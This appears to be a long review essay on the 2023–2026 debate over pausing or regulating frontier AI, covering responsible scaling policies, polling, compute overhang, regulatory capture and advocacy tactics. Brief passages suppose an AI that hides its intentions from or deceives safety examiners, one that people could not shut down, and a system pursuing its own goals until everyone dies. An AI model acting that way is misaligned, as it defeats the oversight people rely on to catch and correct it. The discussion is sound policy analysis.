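Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite of the policy.

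Part of Anthropic's explanation weakens the case for conditional pauses of any kind. Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had come close to its thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. In 2023 the anonymous researcher expected the evidence to become easier to interpret, but events so far fit Manheim's doubt about clear criteria better.

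At the top of his 2023 essay, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader, whose views on pausing were very close to his, wondered how far these ties explained his preference for RSPs. The question is fair because RSPs allowed Anthropic to keep building. But Karnofsky also described a pause as ideal, which he had no need to endorse and which would have hurt the company much more than RSPs.

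The change in 2026 is weak evidence of bad faith in 2023. METR, the testing group that grew out of ARC and developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with the researcher, had written from the start that a company might keep scaling if reckless rivals did. Many people still understood the policy as a promise. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it bound the company. The researcher had wanted a conditional pause written into law, and a company's own policy was a poor substitute.

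The dispute continued in late 2026, with more AI company employees taking part in public. In July, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a pause in AI research and development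 as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

### Five costs of public pressure

The anonymous researcher believed that quiet persuasion was already working. Company heads had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and a bill on responsible scaling was before California's legislature. The researcher thought a public campaign would most likely fail because reaching enough people is so hard. If it succeeded, companies and governments would have much more will to act. The researcher called this "a huge advantage" but thought five drawbacks outweighed it.

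The researcher expected a mass movement to lose the policy's nuance and demand an unconditional pause, because a conditional one takes too long to explain. They accepted that moderates can use pressure from radicals to win something better, as Elmore hoped. But they expected this to work only where people already have a fairly clear idea of the right policy, and they did not think people had one for AI alignment.

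Under public pressure, AI companies would do whatever safety work looked best to outsiders. This is a case of Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. If a school judges its teachers by exam results, for example, they will teach to the exam. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations staff would replace a company's safety researchers. The researcher thought alignment would suffer especially, since the best work on it is technical and hard to explain.

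Governments would also choose policies that looked good. The researcher's possible examples from environmental policy included bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. For AI, they imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Many people in the safety community had criticized RLHF. If voters took up the criticism, legislators might impose burdensome rules on the method. Companies might then switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher expected to be much worse for safety.

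The researcher also expected controversy, because few causes reach a large part of the public without dividing it. Campaigners often said that AI would become controversial anyway, but the researcher had seen no convincing argument for this. Controversy could then lead to deadlock. Politicians can often agree on a subject few voters are watching, but once it becomes prominent, each party has a reason to deny the other a victory.

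The researcher gave most weight to the cost of companies working for appearances, and thought it enough to decide the matter. Karnofsky later described a similar problem at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop alone, so he felt enormous pressure to find that its models had not crossed them, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. This supports the researcher's fear that outside standards distort safety work. But the standard was the kind of conditional commitment the researcher favoured, and Anthropic had adopted it without a mass movement demanding it, so quiet persuasion does not avoid Goodhart's law either.

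The researcher's reasoning also depends on the belief that the best alignment research happens at AI companies. People who work at one have obvious reasons to believe this and to want the public to leave their employer alone. Because the researcher is anonymous, readers cannot tell which company employed them or what they stood to lose. But the researcher wanted a law that could halt their own employer's work. They disliked the early protests for targeting the companies that took safety most seriously, but were glad to see one against Meta. They also admitted that existing campaigns demoralized them, because people won attention with overconfident claims and used it to say that the researcher's work did not help.

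### Asking for proof of safety

Campaigners could also have changed what they asked for. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, October 2023) recommended learning from people who block housing near their homes. These people rarely say they oppose housing. England's most effective opponent of housebuilding calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and in the 1940s it helped shape a planning system in which builders need permission and often receive it only with onerous conditions. Clare thought such groups were wrong about housing but had a method that suited AI. Campaigners could demand independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people who lost work to automation. A company would have to prove its model safe to get permission.

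The first version of Clare's post was frank about the tactic. He wrote of regulations that "ostensibly" aimed at safety, and when he imagined a reader objecting that the requirements seemed hard to meet, he answered, "Well, exactly." The next day, after feedback, he removed both phrases and argued instead that the requirements should be hard to meet because the potential harm was so great. This was an improvement, because the original came close to asking for one thing while hoping for another, which Leahy and Gabe condemned that same month.

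Several readers doubted that Clare was proposing anything different from a pause. If nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, a law that demands proof will stop its development. Elmore had already argued for putting the burden of proof on developers, and the anonymous researcher agreed with that but doubted that it implied a pause. Another reader noted that the campaigns against GM crops, nuclear power and the SCoPEx experiment had opposed them openly.

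One reply compared AI protests with climate protests. This reader argued that housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies and that no country fears falling behind a rival in housing. The climate group Extinction Rebellion had demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and the milder target of 2050 became mainstream. Harrison had credited protest with a large part in that change. But Britain already had a law requiring an 80% cut by 2050, so moderates only had to tighten an existing target. In 2023 there was no comparable law on advanced AI.

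### What the public would support in 2023

Polls from 2023 suggest that Clare was right about which demand was more popular, but that the gap was smaller than it first appears. In April the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. Asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no.

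However, the pause question included a neutral option, which 20% of people chose, while the regulator question offered only yes, no and don't know. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause and 77% supported the regulator, which reduces the gap from 19 points to 10.

Support also varied with the wording. YouGov had found 58–61% in favour of a pause. Rethink Priorities got its lower figure after telling people that some technology leaders had signed the pause letter and that others disagreed with it. According to AI Impacts, a research group, a poll for the AI Policy Institute found 49% in favour of a "legally enforced pause" and 25% against. AI Impacts warned that the institute campaigns for caution on AI and that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too. Support for a regulator also varied. In January, Monmouth University had asked almost the same question about an FDA-like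 agency and found 55% in favour and 41% against.

In the spring of 2023, Rethink Priorities found that Democrats supported the regulator more than Republicans did, but it found no party difference in support for a pause, the demand that critics expected to divide the public.

Few people felt strongly about either demand. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and that 48% expected it to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm. Only 4% chose AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. The organisation warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" because people had barely considered the subject, and that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* doubted that the public would support the pause Karnofsky considered ideal,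 because halting hardware improvements for ten years could effectively dismantle the chip-maker Nvidia and eliminate many jobs.

### Whether radical demands discredit their allies

In 2024 Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, warned that safety advocates relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, which led them to think that an extreme proposal can only widen the window. He argued that such a proposal can also make its author and their allies look unreasonable, especially to busy officials who judge ideas partly by who supports them. He recommended a ratchet, a series of small reforms in which each is useful in itself, is hard to reverse, and makes the next seem less of a leap. He admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence for either view and asked for some.

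Wasil replied that he had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none had complained that people's ideas were too radical. They disliked visitors who were uninformed, wasted their time or did not understand how a proposal becomes law. Many were curious about the more speculative dangers. He advised advocates to think less about how radical a request was and more about what a particular official could use. Another commenter with long experience in Washington added that Congress now passes few bills and tends to make them large, which favours big requests over small ones.

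Wasil's survey was informal, and officials who dismiss radicals may not have met with him. Levin accepted much of Wasil's advice but argued that the more radical an idea is, the better its advocates have to explain it. He also defended small wins such as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on their most advanced models. Levin expected the office that collected the reports to gain knowledge and authority that later laws could extend. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

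By the end, Levin and Wasil disagreed less about raising the alarm than about making radical demands. Both approved of the Center for AI Safety's statement and of Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google, after which he spoke openly about the danger. Wasil also approved of Yudkowsky's TIME article, but Levin did not. Levin regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme policy. Sometimes this seemed to make milder ideas look more reasonable, but people often used it to argue that nobody should listen to those who feared AI. The experiments on animal-rights campaigners give neither man much support, because they found that radical aims alone had little effect on moderates. But their participants were members of the public reading about strangers, while Levin was worried about officials, who meet the moderates in person and may already know that they belong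 to the same small community as the radicals.

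## The case that hasty regulation could raise the risk

Some critics worried more about the campaigns succeeding than failing. In the AI Pause Debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Matthew Barnett feared a pause that nobody could end, and Quintin Pope feared laws that would give too few people control of powerful AI. All three were more optimistic than most of the safety community about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But some of their arguments also troubled people who expected alignment to fail.

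### Belrose's case against a realistic pause

Belrose thought people should evaluate the pause that governments would probably enact, which might differ greatly from the one campaigners had in mind. She expected the United States and some allies to limit the size of training runs, while other countries carried on and chips kept improving.

Her first objection was that a pause would hurt alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch what goes wrong and correct it. A ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would limit safety researchers to models that she thought developers could already align pretty well. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study, so they worked mostly on theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. She feared that a pause would bring those conditions back.

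Several readers thought she exaggerated. One pointed out that a pause would also delay the systems that researchers were trying to control, so safety work would not fall further behind. Another said that early alignment research had achieved little because so few people were doing it. The handful of alignment researchers Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten told him they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. This suggests that a pause of a year or two would not have hindered their work much, though Alexander wanted a broader survey.

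Belrose also expected AI development to move to less careful places. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad, and the researchers least concerned about safety would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps working remotely. Other governments would court investment during the pause. As their countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift their restrictions quickly. Alexander replied that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. That would avoid a one-sided pause, unless the talks created momentum for a bad deal.

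Belrose thought the result could be even worse if every major country did join, because enforcing a worldwide ban would require a global authority so powerful that it might become a permanent tyranny. Since she also expected a partial pause to backfire, her case did not depend on whether a global one was possible.

### How an overhang builds up

If a law stops companies from training larger models while computer chips keep improving, an overhang builds up, and AI capabilities would jump suddenly when larger training runs resume. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this. With gradual progress, developers can test each new system and use trusted older ones to help correct it. After a big enough jump, the new system may be too far ahead of the older ones for them to help.

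She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of t years, a dollar would buy 2^(t/2.5) times as much:

| Length of pause | Computing power per dollar, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |
| 10 years | 16 times |
| 20 years | 256 times |

Belrose gave the figures for ten and twenty years, and the others follow from the same formula. Over the six months requested in the pause letter, better chips would increase the computing a company could buy with the same money by about 15%. Better algorithms would add more if researchers kept finding them. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months. At that rate, six months of better chips and algorithms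 would let a company do about 1.8 times as much with the same money, which is much less than the usual step from one generation of models to the next. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a six-month pause, though a serious one to a long pause that ends suddenly.

Governments could lift a long pause gradually by raising a limit on computing power, as Elmore suggested. Belrose thought this would only partly help, because the amount developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

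One reader proposed a higher limit instead. The reader considered a case in which dangerous AI would take a training run of 10³⁰ operations. A limit of 10²³, far below the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4, would then be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake. A limit of 10²⁸ would still delay dangerous AI and would make both problems much smaller. Since nobody knew how much computation dangerous AI would take, the reader suggested a limit of about 10²⁶ that doubled every year. Someone else objected that a developer could link a hundred models, each trained with 10²⁸ operations, into a single system.

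### Whether anyone wanted the pause Belrose attacked

David Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a "giant straw man", saying nobody was proposing that a few countries stop for a while and then remove every limit. He wanted governments to monitor large computing clusters, make clear that existing laws applied to AI and start building an international system of regulation, with restrictions on the largest models until that system was ready. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap did not guarantee that a treaty would follow. If the negotiations failed, the world might be left with the partial pause she had described.

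Manheim was largely right about what people in the debate wanted. Alexander reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger called for a long pause, but one based on an agreement among many countries. Belrose, however, was predicting what governments would do, and they might not do what the campaigners intended. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky shared her fear of a partial pause, though he was far more worried about alignment than she was.

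Manheim's better reply drew on the history of treaties. He thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked, and he could think of few agreements that had made matters worse, though most fell short of their aims. A reader then offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested CFCs and human cloning, but admitted that neither was quite what the reader had in mind. He later wrote that the discussion had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

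### A pause that nobody can end

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the voluntary halt in 1974 to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

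He thought an AI pause would tend to prolong itself. If developers had to prove their systems safe, they might never succeed, because many people in the safety community feared AI that could hide its intentions from examiners. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, which would make lifting the pause more dangerous and give officials a reason to extend it. People who feared for their jobs might also defend the ban, whatever its original purpose.

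Enforcement would also become harder over time. Barnett suggested that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, about a decade of progress could bring them back down. Any country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and governments had failed to stop tax havens even though the rewards there were much smaller. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

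Barnett had already considered the anonymous lab researcher's alternative, a ban on research into chips and algorithms. Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so he expected stopping it to require worldwide monitoring and limits on what people normally consider free speech. The researcher's answer is more convincing if most scientists would comply willingly than if a few determined ones could make progress in secret.

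Alexander called it "silly" to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries ignore them or refuse to sign, and he expected voters to turn against an AI ban once it threatened their laptops. He added that a ban could go far without a police state, since California had almost stopped building houses. Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, but an AI ban fails if someone can train the forbidden system in Switzerland.

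Alexander thought it more likely that rules would make AI research so slow and annoying that progress stalled for decades. He thought this would carry its own risk. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had more than a 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century.

### Loyal machines with few owners

Pope was less interested in whether to pause than in who would control AI afterwards. He thought AI systems would be much easier to control than people. A developer can try thousands of instructions on a copy of a model, choose everything it learns from and alter its internal workings, and the model has no legal right to object. Governments and rich companies could therefore buy intelligence that reliably obeyed them. A dictator would no longer need thousands of willing officials to read everyone's messages, and Pope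 thought GPT-4 was already capable enough to do this.

Pope did not assume that every regulation would make this worse. He thought a pause that applied equally to all the leading labs would probably spread power more widely, because smaller developers could catch up, while one that covered only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. He was most worried about a panel with broad discretion to approve each new use of AI, because political factions would fight to control it. The panel would also have a reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment, since a solution would end its importance. Pope wanted regulators to decide on narrow safety grounds, using objective measurements where possible.

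The anonymous researcher found Pope's account of extreme centralisation too vague and thought other effects of a pause mattered more. The researcher also noticed that Pope had not addressed an obvious reason AI might be hard to control, which is that it could become much more intelligent than people.

Similar worries arose outside the safety community. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the machine-learning education group fast.ai, warned that regulating AI models themselves could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society. Concentrated power was still a concern in 2026, when Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* described it as a possible "default path" for AI. That essay, which allowed that the AI itself might end up in control, attributed the danger to the best systems' growing need for money, data and electricity, which would concentrate power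 even without new laws.

### How much depends on optimism about alignment

Pope's argument requires the most optimism, because AI can strengthen its owners only if it obeys them. Belrose, also an optimist, stressed that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. She expected training to remove most hidden plans to cause harm. Critics replied that training might only teach a model to act nicer, and that researchers could not yet tell whether its underlying goals had changed.

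In the discussion, Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked. Since she counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, by her estimates such a pause would add more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the alignment risk entirely. The same would be true for someone who shared her estimate of tyranny but accepted Alexander's 20% estimate of the risk from AI. Her conclusion about a global pause therefore depends at least as much on her fear of tyranny as on her optimism about alignment, and Alexander thought that fear was misplaced.

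In the April 2024 discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Barnett also counted the people who would die waiting for medicine that AI might have invented. About 0.7% of the world's population died in a normal year before the pandemic. If AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people already alive. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a pause would have to remove about a fourteenth of it. For someone who put the risk at 80%, removing less than a hundredth would be enough.

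Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, thought a one-year pause around the time of human-level AI would easily pass this test. He expected it to improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might pass but doubted the explanations he had heard for how it would help.

Two of Belrose's objections, the overhang and research moving to other countries, do not depend on optimism about AI, since Karnofsky and Christiano shared them. A pessimist can also doubt that a government will write good rules or enforce them well.

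### Three stories about a safety agency

In July 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn posted *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about AI regulation going wrong. Some of the stories were deliberately incompatible with each other, and 1a3orn did not expect all of them to come true, but strongly expected to see more than one of the patterns in the stories if governments regulated AI heavily.

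In one story, a safety engineer, Alice, suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. The model has passed the standard safety checks, but the new federal AI safety agency is holding it up because the model struggles to recognise people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaks an equity rule. Congress passed the rules before a technical breakthrough made them out of date. Alice's manager tells her to work only on the agency's complaint or lose her job. The company still has a safety team, but compliance has taken up its time. The anonymous lab researcher feared that public pressure would distort safety work in much the same way, but in Alice's story an outdated rule distorts it without that pressure.

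In another story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The agency refuses its request but approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and defence contractors. These organisations have long-standing relationships with the government, and officials designed the application process around their kind of request. One character explains that the coalition behind the agency had incompatible goals, so the agency has procedures but no coherent purpose. As a result, its rules restrict the safety research that some of its founders wanted to encourage.

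The darkest story begins with a law against training models above a certain size without a licence. The law makes all useful open models illegal, so everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies. Their profits double, and they use AI to take over one industry after another. Eventually three companies produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and largely dictate government policy. 1a3orn later agreed with a reader that this story mixed up the harms of banning open models with those of concentrating power.

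Stories cannot show how often regulation fails in these ways. Alexander argued that it usually errs by blocking too much. American nuclear regulators had allowed hardly any new plants, drug regulators kept out useful medicines along with dangerous ones, and San Francisco's planners blocked most housing, good as well as bad. He overstated the nuclear safety record when he wrote that there had been no major American accident since 1975, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But if an AI agency behaved like these regulators, progress would slow greatly or stop, and someone who feared extinction might accept that.

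This is a fairly good answer to the story about Alice, since an agency that delays a dangerous model over face recognition still delays it. It does not answer the other two stories, in which officials block small developers and researchers while the largest companies continue. Alexander also acknowledged that even a very cautious agency could fail if an AI deceived its examiners or was too dangerous to test safely.

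### Laws passed for the wrong reason

Mikhail Samin was far more pessimistic about alignment than Belrose. He believed AI would kill everyone unless governments stopped companies from building superintelligence before researchers knew how to align it. But in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023), he warned that some advocates were asking for regulation without telling officials why.

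Suppose advocates talk only about biological weapons and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Officials respond with a law against both. One company spends $2 billion preventing jailbreaks, another sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data, and both keep building more powerful models. Eventually a system starts to pursue its own goals, and everyone dies.

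Samin thought it would be hard to correct such a law in time. Advocates would have to explain that they had been worried about a different and much greater danger all along. Officials might feel deceived, and others would have supported the law believing that AI could go ahead once companies fixed the stated problems. He therefore wanted advocates to explain the risk of extinction from the start and trust officials to understand it.

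In 2024 Levin argued almost the opposite, that small reforms make later ones easier. The two views are compatible if an early law creates an office that can study new dangers and gain authority, but the law in Samin's example would not create one.

Samin also feared that warnings would attract governments to the technology. If an intelligence agency hears that AI may soon be able to hack almost anything, it may decide to build that AI first. Another forum writer wanted a pause and expected AI to kill everyone within the decade, but shared this worry and thought PauseAI's campaigning was about as likely to be doing harm as good.

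One reader replied that even imperfect rules would establish AI as a hazardous industry that needs supervision. As an illustration, the reader supposed an 80% chance that AI would advance slowly enough for governments to learn from early accidents. If a modest approach had a 50% chance of working in that case and no chance otherwise, it would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 5% for an ambitious approach. Samin doubted the assumption behind these numbers. He expected governments to respond to early accidents by protecting AI from criminals and investing in it, since they would see no reason to ban something so valuable unless someone had warned them about the risk of extinction.

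Samin then talked to people in policy and softened his position somewhat. He accepted that advocates might use other risks to get a meeting and then bring up extinction. But people in Washington also confirmed some of his fears, and he warned that newcomers who contacted officials without coordinating with other groups could ruin work already under way. He later added a note saying that his views had changed further and that the post no longer fully represented them.

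### Regulatory capture as a cause of danger

Regulatory capture could make a catastrophe more likely even if everyone who asked for regulation was sincere, though people usually bring it up to question someone's motives. Large companies have more lawyers, more money and better contacts than their rivals, so a law meant to restrain them may restrain everyone else.

Tabarrok doubted that governments would handle the danger better than companies, arguing in the discussion that owners often think further ahead than politicians. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no similar incentive. The comparison does not fit AI well, since most victims of a catastrophe would own no part of the company that caused it.

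Kokotajlo objected that supporters of regulation already knew how often it goes wrong, but wanted to try it because they thought an unregulated world was even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He had seen little writing about how regulatory capture might increase the danger, and he did not think supporters had considered it "very much". He thought the rules that the most pessimistic people wanted might lead to totalitarianism, or leave alignment to governments that were worse at it than companies. So he suspected that people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% were no longer natural allies of those who put it above 80%.

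Wasil replied that nearly all the serious policy people he regularly talked to had thought about regulatory capture, at least enough to name the relatively easy examples. He also thought people who wanted the same policies should form alliances, even if they disagreed about the size of the risk. He saw many options between no regulation and a full pause, such as licences, reporting requirements and preparation for emergencies.

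Ngo accepted Wasil's description but said he had meant something more thorough, such as a paper, a blog post or a talk. By that standard Wasil had not answered him, because naming a danger is different from working out how to avoid it. Pope and 1a3orn had both written about related dangers in 2023, but as critics. Ngo's complaint surprised Kokotajlo, who remembered repeatedly raising capture in their conversations, calling it the most likely outcome and seriously questioning whether his own work was helping.

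Kokotajlo feared what another commenter called a "selective pause", which would stop smaller developers while the largest companies continued. He thought the combination of tests and safeguards then popular with policymakers carried a high risk of this, and said he had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with that approach. He considered some other proposals better than a pause and easier to pass, but he thought companies could corrupt them more easily, which was why demanding a pause appealed to him. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build human-level AI in secret.

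## The case that campaigning would cost credibility and talent

Other people in the safety community worried more about what campaigning would do to the community than about the laws campaigners might win. They feared that the public would stop believing its warnings and that talented AI researchers would avoid the community. The four writers who raised these worries in 2023 all saw some value in speaking publicly about the danger, and one had signed the pause letter.

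### Warnings that come too early

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 pleased much of the community. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it. Two days after the statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz celebrated the news coverage in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* and noted that nobody laughed this time when someone asked about the danger at the White House.

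Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, wrote on the EA Forum in June 2023 that efforts to raise awareness "may have been too successful too soon". He thought AI that could threaten humanity's existence was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, though he admitted that he had no rigorous model behind this intuition. But the public was hearing a very urgent message. Geoffrey Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years, and colleagues outside the field often concluded that the danger was close.

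Ó hÉigeartaigh then imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought many benefits, along with harms like those AI ethics researchers had predicted, perhaps somewhat worse. Nothing close to a catastrophe has happened. People remember the alarm of 2023 as a little silly, much as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on environmental and economic collapse that many came to regard as a false alarm. Politicians who staked their reputations on the danger are embarrassed. Yet the most dangerous period is only beginning, and advocates need leaders' support when it is hardest to get.

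The boy in the fable lied about the wolf. In this scenario the advocates are right about the danger, and most of them never gave a date, but they lose their credibility anyway because listeners assumed one. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not conclude that they should have kept quiet, since the world might need decades to prepare. He gave them this advice:

- Say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade. Then explain why people should discuss it now: it could come sooner, today's choices will have lasting effects, and the problems need much more work.
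- Don't gloat about winning the public debate, because advocates could lose it again within five years.
- Don't antagonise AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased software. Work with them on shared aims, including outside testing of models, licensing, liability and oversight of powerful technology companies.
- Don't assume that everyone now agrees. Most AI researchers probably do not, and some may push back hard.
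- Think about how to handle the embarrassment of politicians who spoke up early.

The advice about ethics researchers was partly tactical. Some of them had criticized the pause letter for drawing attention away from harms the industry was already causing, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the talk of extinction a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued since 2019 that the two fields overlapped. He now added that in five years' time the ethics researchers would quite likely look like the ones who had been right.

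He had good reason to doubt the apparent consensus. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed the extinction statement without believing that AI threatened extinction. He had read it as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which he took seriously but did not panic about, and the headlines surprised him. Silicon Republic reported that Barry O'Sullivan, an AI professor in Ireland, called the extinction narrative "irresponsible scaremongering" in a tweet the day after the statement. Only surveys of machine-learning researchers could show how many agreed with these two.

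Several readers found the imagined 2028 implausible. One argued that even if the most powerful AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing very impressive things by 2033, and people would see that more was coming. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader argued that even if research stalled, companies would still be turning existing models into personal assistants and automating more and more tasks, so the public would be unlikely to dismiss AI as it had dismissed nanotechnology.

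Another reader replied that people can be impressed by a technology without fearing it. This reader predicted that developers would keep their chatbots well behaved, users would enjoy them, and critics would accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful. The public might instead turn against AI over lost jobs and misinformation, but the reader doubted that this would make AI safer, since it might only limit how businesses used AI while research continued rapidly. The reply points to a gap in the first reader's argument, because rapid progress would confirm what advocates had said about AI's power without confirming their warnings about losing control of it.

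Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later took almost the opposite view of cautious messages, arguing in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* that advocates did damage when they spoke timidly of a small chance of disaster. One commenter wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the matter thought the danger was really small, and another offered Quintin Pope as an exception, recalling his estimate as about 1%. Soares and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed less than it seems, because Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted advocates to admit that they did not know when the danger would arrive, and they could do that while saying plainly that it was large.

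### Alarm is easier to spread than to steer

By the spring of 2023, Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, had more practice talking to the public than most of his colleagues. He had spent a year discussing AI risk in Czech newspapers and podcasts, on public radio and on national television. He considered this a fairly safe experiment because a clumsy phrase in Czech rarely spreads to other languages.

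He tried to explain the danger and answer questions, and avoided campaigning for anything in particular. When an interviewer asked why people could not simply shut down a dangerous AI, he replied that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange would be practically impossible because so many people would defend it. He also avoided describing a single scenario, because the interviewer would then suggest a way to prevent it, but an AI much more intelligent than people could find other ways to threaten them. He compared people in that position to chimpanzees, who cannot imagine most of the ways humans could harm them.

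Kulveit treated experts' disagreements in the same way. Yann LeCun, then a vice-president at Meta, had argued that humanity could control AI because it already manages to raise children and regulate corporations. Kulveit told his audience that LeCun's confidence rested on comparisons they could judge for themselves, not on his knowledge of machine learning. Kulveit found the comparison with corporations worrying.

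He did not want to spread what he called the "doom memeplex". A memeplex is a bundle of ideas that people pass on together, and Kulveit thought that bundles like this one, much like AI systems, were far easier to summon than to control. He gave several reasons for avoiding it:

- People in terror or mental pain are poorly placed to see a problem clearly.
- A group that forms around the expectation of doom has little reason to notice when someone finds a solution.
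- Such a group tends to reward members who give high estimates of the chance of doom.
- Fear of AI and the race to build it feed each other.

Kulveit explained the last point in reply to a reader. He thought products of the race, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, had probably done more to spread fear of AI than all the safety community's earlier outreach. He also argued that anyone who accepts the warnings accepts that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that somebody will almost certainly build it, and that some of these people conclude they had better build it first. In his view, Elon Musk's worries about safety, which helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, had probably advanced AI more than all the enthusiasts before then.

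OpenAI is a serious example, but it counts against quiet persuasion as much as against campaigning, because Musk and his co-founders started the company in 2015, long before the safety community began campaigning. One reader also doubted that fear of AI mainly helps the race to build it. This reader accepted that fear might draw some people into building AI at first, but expected it to persuade many more to want AI slowed down and to support laws to do so.

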